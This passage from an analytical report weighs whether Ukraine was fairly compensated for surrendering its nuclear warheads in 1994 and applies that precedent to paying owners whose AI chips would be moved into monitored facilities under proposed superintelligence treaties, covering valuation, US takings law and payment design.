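Belarus had few strategic warheads, all on mobile missiles that were easy to withdraw, so it had little to bargain with. Kazakhstan, which had nearly three-quarters as many warheads as Ukraine, is a better comparison. In early 1992 President Nursultan Nazarbayev closely followed Ukraine's position, and Russian officials thought he might try to keep some of the weapons. By May he had returned to his original preference for giving them up. The uranium in Kazakhstan was worth as much per kilogram as the uranium in Ukraine, so its value cannot explain why Kazakhstan settled quickly and Ukraine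 did not.

Budjeryn's book makes the point that how readily each republic gave up its weapons depended heavily on its relations with Russia, which Möser thinks deserves more prominence. Ukraine was quarrelling with Moscow over the Black Sea Fleet, and in July 1993 the Russian parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the fleet's base in Crimea, was a Russian city. Belarus and Kazakhstan had no such dispute. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that Ukraine's demand for payment was partly a demand that Russia treat it as a separate state with property of its own. It also suggests that a government on good terms with the recipient may hand over a valuable asset for very little.

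### The negotiators' and historians' verdicts

Dubinin believed that Russia and Ukraine were close to a deal without the Americans. He had a stake in thinking so, because the Americans took over his negotiation, but his drafts did contain the fuel formula that the presidents later adopted. By his own account, however, the Massandra agreement broke down over whether Ukraine would send all its warheads, not over the price. His account therefore supports the view that Russia's payment offer was acceptable and that something else was missing.

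Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian delegation until that August, told The Ukrainian Week that Kravchuk removed him for refusing to sign away the strategic warheads, and that his successor initialled everything within two weeks. In his view, Moscow wrote the plan for Ukraine's disarmament, and Kyiv's leaders followed it because they still thought like Soviet officials. As evidence, he says he heard from Sergey Rogov, a Russian arms control specialist, at a 2018 conference in Siena that by the end of 1989 Moscow had worked out how to gather the whole arsenal in Russia if the Soviet Union fell apart. Moscow may well have had such a plan, but The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine’s Status as a Non-Nuclear Weapon State* finds no evidence for Kostenko's further suggestion that the Ukrainians who drafted the 1990 non-nuclear pledge were unknowingly part of an outside plan.

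Kostenko also claims that the United States was ready to back a slower disarmament with better compensation until Kyiv gave in to Russia, and that Clinton told Kravchuk so. This is hard to reconcile with Clinton's stop in Kyiv, where he pressed Kravchuk not to abandon the deal. Kostenko's account is valuable evidence of many Ukrainians' feelings about the terms, but weak evidence of American intentions.

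Pifer, who helped negotiate the deal, saw payment as one of four demands that Ukraine needed met, and he called the outcome a "win-win-win". On 13 January 2014, weeks before Russia seized Crimea, he used the phrase again in an anniversary article for Brookings, the Washington research institute where he worked. He has since written that the process might have gone very differently if anyone in Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion.

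Budjeryn, the historian among the four, took no part in the talks and had access to Ukrainian archives. She argues that Ukraine had more agency than people usually assume, yet she told Pankieiev that it had "very little leverage", mainly because Russia supplied its gas, oil and nuclear fuel. The two claims are compatible, because Ukraine's leaders could choose to disarm for their own reasons without being able to dictate what they got for it. The PIR Center's *Ukraine* (2025), a Moscow institute's review of her book, accepts her view that disarmament was a deliberate choice but criticises her for neglecting Russia's cooperation and its payment in fuel.

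### Fairness by the value of the uranium

Valued at fuel prices, Ukraine's compensation was reasonably good for the strategic warheads and poor for the tactical ones. The 1,800 fuel assemblies that Russia says it supplied contained uranium worth at most about $600 million at the contract price, or 79% of what the annex's rate implied for the whole arsenal. The debt relief for the tactical warheads came to $199 million, or 44% of the sum the two governments had agreed on in principle. In total, Ukraine received about $800 million, roughly two-thirds of a possible $1.2 billion.

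That estimate is generous because it counts cancelled debt at face value and assumes that all the fuel was the more expensive kind. It also uses a negotiated figure for the tactical warheads, whose uranium nobody outside Russia ever measured. The PIR Center states that Russia fulfilled its obligations. Nobody can disprove this because the presidents never published the total amount of fuel due, and that is a fault in the terms.

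### What Ukraine could realistically have obtained

Ukraine's compensation may have been below market value and still the best it could get. Ukraine had some room to ask for more, because Washington would not let Russia's $12 billion uranium contract go ahead until the dispute with Ukraine was settled. At a 5% discount rate, each year of delay cost Russia more than $300 million, over a third of the strategic uranium's total value to Ukraine. But Ukraine, which could not pay for its reactor fuel, was losing more from the delay. Washington could also have let the contract proceed without Ukraine if Kyiv had looked like the obstacle.

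Kostenko's alternative was to eliminate only the share that the Rada later named in its November resolution, and to bargain separately over the rest. This would have preserved Ukraine's leverage for longer, but it would also have kept START I from entering into force, because Russia insisted that Ukraine join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first. Many of the warheads would have expired during the bargaining. Even the slowest timetable consistent with Kravchuk's promises to Bush, seven years from START I's entry into force, would have ended in December 2001, so Ukraine would still have had no nuclear weapons in 2014.

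NATO membership, which Kostenko and later Ukrainian leaders said would have been proper compensation, was not on offer. The alliance did not invite even Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join until 1997. In July 1993 Tarasyuk proposed a treaty on security guarantees, which American officials strongly resisted. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, an opinion article that condemns American policy, quotes a note by White House official Nicholas Burns on a March 1992 memorandum. Burns recognized that many Ukrainian leaders feared Russia and would want a guarantee, and added, "We cannot give them what they want".

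The same article shows that the policy had opponents in Washington. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, resisted removing the weapons from Russia's neighbours, and some officials thought a small Ukrainian arsenal might usefully check Russian power. Baker, the secretary of state, wanted a single nuclear successor to the Soviet Union, and nobody in the government chose to challenge him. If Cheney's view had prevailed, Ukraine might have faced much less pressure, but it would still have had to pay for the weapons and deal with Russia's reaction.

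Ukraine could more plausibly have obtained better payment terms. It could have asked for a published total for the fuel, and for a signed figure for the tactical warheads before it sent the last few trains. Neither request would have required the United States to defend Ukraine, and Russia had already agreed in principle to both payments.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's security assurances began as a restatement of existing American commitments. Baker was unenthusiastic at first because he expected other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. Timbie, the State Department adviser, pointed out that Ukraine would automatically receive an American promise about nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He later suggested adding promises the United States had already made to every signatory of the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on security in Europe.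 Baker agreed because none of this created a new obligation.

In the memorandum, which they signed with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain undertook to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion
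- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies
- consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments

None of the security assurances committed anyone to defend Ukraine. The Americans insisted on the word "assurance" because "guarantee" implied the kind of commitment they gave to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so in January 1994 the American delegation read a statement into the negotiating record that "guarantee" in those languages meant "assurance" in English. The other two delegations confirmed this. Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew the commitment was limited, although Ukrainians reading the text in their own language could easily have thought it was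 stronger.

The memorandum had some value. Budjeryn notes that no other country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a comparable set of written commitments, and considers the memorandum the best Ukraine could have got in 1994. France and China gave parallel assurances. Ukraine made little use of any of these commitments. In his January 2014 article, Pifer found it curious that Kyiv had never invoked the memorandum, even when it clashed with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003 or when Russia used trade sanctions in 2013 to keep it from signing an agreement with the European Union.

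### The breaches of 2014 and 2022

In 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea, and Russian security and military forces instigated fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Both times it broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force. It also violated the UN Charter and its 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine.

The PIR Center's reviewer stresses that the memorandum was not legally binding. Budjeryn calls this argument moot, because the UN Charter already bound Russia not to attack its neighbours. She is right about the law, but a binding treaty might not have helped either, since Russia broke two binding treaties. No one had a duty to act on Ukraine's behalf. The promise to go to the Security Council applied only if nuclear weapons were involved, and Russia has a veto there. In a conventional invasion, the United States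 and Britain were obliged only to consult. The reviewer says that they too failed to deliver fully on their commitments, but does not name one that they broke. Budjeryn thinks that, as signatories, they should have led the negotiations after 2014 instead of leaving them to Germany and France.

In a narrow sense, the invasions do not show that the compensation failed. Russia had supplied the fuel by 1998 and agreed on the last of the debt relief in 2000, long before it attacked. The negotiators set the payment by the value of the uranium and never tried to include the risk of invasion. If Russia had paid twice as much, it could still have invaded. Ukraine might have spent the extra money on defence, but this seems unlikely, since Budjeryn describes its armed forces before the war as having suffered decades of looting and neglect.

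A serious objection to treating the two promises separately is that Ukraine gave up both the uranium and whatever security the weapons provided. It received reactor fuel for the uranium and assurances for the security. If the assurances were worthless, Ukraine was compensated only for the uranium, the less valuable of the two. This is a good reason to call the bargain as a whole unfair in its outcome. But the shortfall lies in the security promise, and no reasonable price for reactor fuel could have covered it.

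The compensation may still have contributed to the harm, because the exchange of fuel for warheads worked so well that Ukraine soon had no leverage left. A less efficient arrangement might have given Ukraine more time to ask for something better, though the American position gives little reason to think Ukraine would have succeeded.

How much security Ukraine lost by giving up the weapons depends on what they could have done. The National Interest cites Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, as saying that a single nuclear missile in Ukrainian hands would have been enough to protect its independence. That might be true of a missile Ukraine could launch and maintain, but it had none, and Budjeryn points out that it also lacked the industry to sustain a deterrent. Pifer adds that if Russia had concluded that Ukraine would keep the weapons, Ukraine would have faced the resulting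 crisis alone. Trying to keep them might therefore have prevented the war of 2022 or caused a different one in the 1990s, and nobody can say with much confidence which was more likely.

American officials discussed the risk of war between Russia and Ukraine early on. In late 1991 Baker asked an adviser to Gorbachev about it, and specified that he meant "a normal war". But in her interviews and archival research, Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv of a major Russian attack. Judged by the standards of 1994 rather than in hindsight, the assurances were weak protection against a risk that most of the people involved thought was small.

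### What Ukrainian officials have said since 2024

Ukraine's leaders now call the bargain a mistake, and they almost always mean its security terms. In October 2024, after meeting European Union leaders in Brussels, President Volodymyr Zelensky argued that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, as Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy reveals Trump talk on Ukraine’s NATO plea, cites Budapest Memorandum failings* reports. Thirty years after the Budapest Memorandum was signed, he said it had not worked for a single day, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy*.

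In an interview with the Italian newspaper Il Foglio in January 2025, Zelensky said that Ukraine should not have given up the weapons, "based on the fact that we were attacked". The Kyiv Independent reports that he considered NATO the only real guarantee, then and now. Ukrinform's *Zelensky* quotes him as calling the exchange "absolutely stupid, illogical, and very irresponsible". He said "What did we get? Nothing." on the podcast The Rest Is Politics, as quoted in Ukrinform's *In exchange for giving up nuclear weapons*.

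Zelensky's claim is not literally true, because Ukraine got several years' supply of reactor fuel, some debt relief and hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid. In December 2024, the National Security Archive concluded from declassified documents that Ukraine had "bargained hard" for a trade in its own interest. But Zelensky was talking about protection from Russia, and fuel that the power stations had burned by about 2000 does not address that complaint.

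On 23 September 2025 Zelenskyy told the UN Security Council that the Budapest Memorandum had failed and that international promises can turn into "blabbering". Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy* (2025) reports him saying that Ukraine was now building a new security system with Britain, France and more than 30 other countries, and was counting on American support. Euromaidan Press's *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) reports that on the memorandum's anniversary that December, the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wrote that Ukraine no longer trusted "empty pledges" and relied on the strength of its army and weapons.

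Ukraine has not renounced its side of the bargain. In February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Britain and France were preparing to supply Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Zelensky answered that Ukraine had none and referred to the 1994 memorandum.

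## Compensating owners of AI chips moved into monitored facilities

Some proposed treaties on artificial intelligence would ask owners of valuable AI chips to give up control of them for public safety, much as Ukraine gave up its warheads. Companies use thousands of these specialised processors to train and run AI systems. Governments that know where the chips are and how they are being used can tell whether anyone is breaking a limit on training.

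The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent this, which would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned amount of training.

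Inspectors would have to be near the chips because those now in use have no secure way to report how they are being used. In a monitored building, inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, film the machines and cut the power if necessary. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips. If governments closed the chip factories as well, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers preferred monitoring because people could keep using existing AI services.

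Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. The AI Futures Project published a similar idea in July 2026. Under its Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises, the United States and China would move nearly all chips to licensed data centres that each country could audit. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends an earlier step, selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and renting them computing power over the internet instead, so that governments have fewer scattered chips to collect later.

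### What the proposals offer owners

The MIRI draft covers payment in one paragraph, under the heading "Storage and Compensation Programs". Governments could buy chips outright, or owners could keep their chips and house them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The draft gives no formula for the price.

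Scher and colleagues see payment mainly as a way to find chips. They rate it as very useful to national authorities for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but give it no role for the largest clusters, which satellites can spot. The money would therefore serve to induce small owners to come forward, whether or not it matched what they lost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. In the terms of 1994, most of this is assistance rather than compensation.

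Other proposals cover compensation for owners in less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in their eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which is payment to owners, and they do not address legal and commercial obstacles. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries that accept the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems create.

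None of these works draws on the 1994 compensation. Scher and colleagues look widely for precedents in the history of arms control, including START I, and a footnote mentions the Nunn-Lugar programme as the origin of a centre that employed Soviet weapons scientists, but they do not mention the compensation for Ukraine's uranium. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the draft to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and a talk on a MIRI treaty proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes access to civil nuclear power as "sort of" compensation for countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons. That bargain rewards countries for a promise and sets no price on any object. The Trilateral Statement is a closer precedent for buying chips, because Ukraine handed over warheads and Russia compensated it for the uranium in them.

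### Title and value

In 1994 the presidents agreed to pay for the uranium's value without deciding who held title to it. Title to chips is usually undisputed, and an owner could keep it and most of the income while losing control of the chips. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move, and their owners would use them remotely. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, says this would not be too onerous because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for a start-up that rents computing power anyway, but a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patient records in the building would lose the main benefit of owning them.

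Legal title would also be worth little to an owner who could not use the chips. If inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off. If a country withdraws from the treaty, it must send its large clusters abroad or permanently disable them. An owner could therefore lose the full value of its chips because of a decision by its government, and the draft does not say who would compensate it.

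### One chip valued four ways

Suppose a company bought an H100 in mid-2025 for $31,250, a sixteenth of MIRI's $500,000, and the government wants it at the end of 2026. The other figures here are assumptions for late 2026, not quoted prices. The company could resell the chip for $15,000. It rents the chip for $2 an hour, 70% of the time, which brings in $12,264 a year, and spends $4,000 a year on electricity, space and staff. Newer chips lower the rent by a quarter each year.

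On these assumptions, the chip earns $8,264 after costs in 2027, then $5,198, $2,899 and $1,174 in the next three years. In the fifth year, the rent no longer covers the running costs, so the company switches the chip off. At a discount rate of 10%, the four years of income are worth about $14,800 at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price less depreciation | $31,250, less 18 months of a five-year life | $21,875 |
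| Resale price | Assumed | $15,000 |
| Lost income | Four years of net rent, discounted at 10% | $14,800 |
| Scrap | Assumed value of the metals | $50 |

The resale price is close to the lost income because a buyer pays for the income that the chip will bring, so a government that paid for both would be compensating the owner twice for the same loss. Depreciated cost is easy to calculate but depends on the useful life chosen for the chip, and falls to $15,625 if that life is three years instead of five. Scrap is worth almost nothing, partly because the MIRI draft forbids salvaging or reselling parts without permission.

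Ukraine's compensation was based on the uranium's value as reactor fuel, its only lawful use. If chip owners were also compensated for value in lawful use, the amount would depend heavily on whether the government valued the chips before or after a ban. An H100 chip is worth about $15,000 before a ban, when it has many lawful uses, and $50 after a total ban.

If the company only has to move the chip, it loses much less. Suppose moving it costs $500, a month out of service costs another $700, and restrictions in the new facility reduce the chip's rent by 20%, a loss over four years with a present value of $5,500. The company then loses $6,700, or 45% of what it would lose if the government destroyed the chip.

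Even that may be too high. The MIRI draft would also ban research into better chips, so old chips would become obsolete more slowly. If the rent dropped by 20% and stayed there, four years of income would be worth $18,400. Even after moving costs, that is more than the company could have expected without a treaty. But companies that rent chips to train large systems would leave the market, and if that halved the rent permanently, the income would be worth only $6,800. Nobody could know in advance which effect would be larger, so a government would do better to cover moving costs at once and decide on compensation for lost rent after seeing a year or two of actual prices.

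### When American law requires payment

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which normally means the market price when the property is taken. But a government that restricts dangerous property without taking it often owes nothing.

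Owners have the strongest claim if the government physically takes their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices without compensating them. The Court held that this was a taking even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. A government that took title to chips and promised the former owners a share of the rent would probably have to compensate them too.

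Monitoring a data centre in place is a harder case. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court found a taking where New York made a landlord accept a cable television company's equipment on her roof, though it took up very little space. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it found another in a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Data centre owners could cite both cases against permanent cameras and resident inspectors. However, the Court in *Cedar Point* made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence, and Scher and colleagues point out that federal inspectors already work permanently in nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it required a licence for large clusters, with inspection as a condition.

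Courts have long allowed governments to ban harmful uses of property without paying. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer got nothing when Kansas's ban on alcohol made his brewery almost worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered an owner to cut down his cedar trees because they carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. He received $100 towards the cost of felling them, which would be called assistance in the terms used for Ukraine, but no compensation for the value of the standing trees.

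Recent cases about gun accessories are closer to a chip ban, because the owners had to give up movable goods they had bought legally. In 2018 a federal agency ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster. A federal appeals court denied them compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), reasoning that an older law already banned machine guns and that the agency had authority to decide what the ban covered. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's reading of that law in 2024. Chip owners could argue that no older law limits their right to own the chips. But in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), another appeals court found no taking when Maryland passed a new ban on similar devices, because the state did not take them for itself or give them to anyone else. The Supreme Court also remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*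 (1992) that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

For restrictions that fall between a seizure and a plain safety ban, courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government has taken. A 45% loss would probably not justify compensation by itself, since courts have refused it for much larger losses. Expectations could also count against recent buyers, since treaties like MIRI's were already under public discussion when they bought their chips.

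A temporary order to switch off chips would cause a lasting loss of value, unlike the temporary building ban in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). The Court held that this 32-month ban around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value afterwards. The H100 in the example would lose almost 90% of its remaining net income in 32 months, so its owner could reasonably argue that a temporary order was permanent in effect.

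American law thus gives the government a strong incentive to impose a safety ban, which would be cheaper than buying the chips. But owners who expect no compensation have good reason to hide their chips. Congress could choose to pay them even where the Constitution does not require it.

### Payment in computing time

Computing time in a monitored facility could compensate chip owners as reactor fuel compensated Ukraine in 1994. At $2 an hour, $15,000 buys 7,500 hours on an H100, which would last the company a little over a year at its usual rate of use. The owners' chips could supply the hours, just as uranium from the warheads could supply the fuel. In the example, running a chip for an hour costs about 65 cents and the owner values that hour at $2, so a government with idle chips could compensate owners cheaply this way. But if the government takes a chip and gives the owner time on it,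 the result is much the same as letting the owner keep the chip and use it remotely. Payment in computing time is more useful where the government destroys the owner's chips, or where a small owner would rather not own any.

A university or start-up might welcome compensation in computing time, which it needs anyway, but an investment fund that owns chips only to rent them out would want money. The contract would also have to specify the type of chip as well as the number of hours. Otherwise the operator could supply its oldest machines, much as the 1994 annex left Russia free to send cheaper fuel.

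Computing time loses value faster than uranium. If the company used its 7,500 hours evenly over three years while rents fell by a quarter each year, it would receive about $11,600 worth of computing instead of $15,000. A dollar credit that the owner could spend at current rents would avoid this loss.

### Payment in stages

Unlike Ukraine, chip owners could sue if they were not paid, so they would have less need for a staged exchange, but they would still want proof that the money was available before giving up their chips. The government would want proof that it was getting all the chips and that they worked. The money could sensibly be held in escrow and released as inspectors matched serial numbers and tested each batch. The MIRI draft already provides for most of the necessary records, since it requires a register of chips with serial numbers and lets inspectors watch transfers.

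The draft also has a timetable that payment could follow. Authorities would bring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100 H100s, could take two years. That two-year period conflicts with the main text, which gives countries 120 days to gather every covered cluster. Negotiators would have to resolve the conflict before deciding which owners were late and should be paid less.

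At the end of the 1994 exchange, Ukraine bore the risk that the other side would not deliver everything it owed. In a chip exchange, the government would bear that risk, because an owner could hand over most of a cluster, collect the money and hide the remaining chips. The government could hold back a tenth of each payment until it had checked the owner's purchases against the manufacturer's sales records.

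### Private owners and their lenders

Ukraine negotiated as one state on behalf of everyone with an interest in its warheads, but a single cluster may involve an owner, a lender, a landlord and customers who have paid in advance. Suppose the company still owes $18,000 on the loan it used to buy its H100. If the government pays the resale price of $15,000, the lender takes all of it. The company then has no chip and still owes $3,000, so it would have little reason to cooperate.

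Lenders also have rights. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had a legal claim on unfinished boats for materials that the builder had not paid for. The Navy took the boats, which made the claims unenforceable, and the Supreme Court held that it owed the suppliers compensation. A chip programme would have to find such creditors before it paid the owner, or it might have to pay twice. Foreign owners could also sue. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Court held that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the United States had requisitioned.

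Payments to technology companies would also meet political resistance. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the federal government to rule out any bailout and lists the support the industry already receives, including tax subsidies and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centres. Compensation for property that the government takes is not a bailout, but it would look very much like one if the government paid the full purchase price for chips that had lost half their value.

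### Incentives to wait and to buy

Unlike warhead uranium, a chip loses much of its value in a year. In the example, the income that the H100 can still earn falls from $14,800 to $8,000 over that year. If the government offered a fixed $15,000 with no deadline, the company would gain by keeping the chip for another year, earning $8,264, and then handing it over for the same $15,000. The offer should therefore fall over time, at least as fast as the chip's market price.

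A generous price would also attract speculators. If the government paid the depreciated cost of $21,875 for chips that sell for $15,000, they could make almost $7,000 on each chip. The usual remedy is to pay only for chips that the owner bought by a set date before the government announced the programme. *United States v. Cors* (1949) offers some help here. In that case, about a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay the part of the price that its own wartime demand had created.

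Compensation is harder to decide for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. At $15,000 each, buying them would cost between $1.5 billion and $15 billion. Paying would reward the smugglers' customers, but refusing to pay would encourage them to keep the chips hidden, and those are the chips that treaty inspectors most need to find. Paying a lower price and promising not to prosecute might be the best compromise.

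Owners who complied early could feel cheated and ask for more if later ones got a better price. Russia tried to avoid such claims by keeping its payment for the tactical warheads confidential, but a programme with thousands of private owners could not keep its prices secret for long. If a government bought 950,000 chips at $15,000 each and then had to offer $20,000 for the last 50,000, the increase would cost $250 million for the late sellers alone, or $5 billion for everyone. Promising at the start that nobody will get a better price later would remove the reason to wait, if owners believed it. Owners who had moved their chips voluntarily before any programme existed would also need a promise of compensation, or the most cooperative companies would be the only ones to get nothing.

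### The scale of the payments

The world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If each were worth as much as the H100 in the example, buying and destroying them all would cost about $300 billion, 250 times the roughly $1.2 billion that Ukraine could have claimed for all its warheads. Compensating owners for moving them, at $6,700 per chip, would cost about $135 billion. These estimates are rough because many of the chips are newer and more expensive than the H100, and those in large data centres could stay where they are.

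The total is also growing quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on data centres at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide. If half of the worldwide spending goes on chips, companies are buying nearly $500 billion worth a year. That is more than the whole existing stock would sell for in the example, so waiting a year could more than double the cost of a buyout.

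Limits on production would make existing chips scarcer and more valuable, which could let governments compensate some owners without spending public money. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* mentions a version of this for consumer hardware, in which Plan A would consider a cap with tradable permits if production were heading for about twice its current level. Existing owners who received free permits from a government could sell them.

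The cheapest approach would be to pay only small owners, as the MIRI draft implies. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to large companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and owners Epoch AI could not identify. At $6,700 each, moving those chips would cost about $23 billion, still almost 20 times Ukraine's whole claim.
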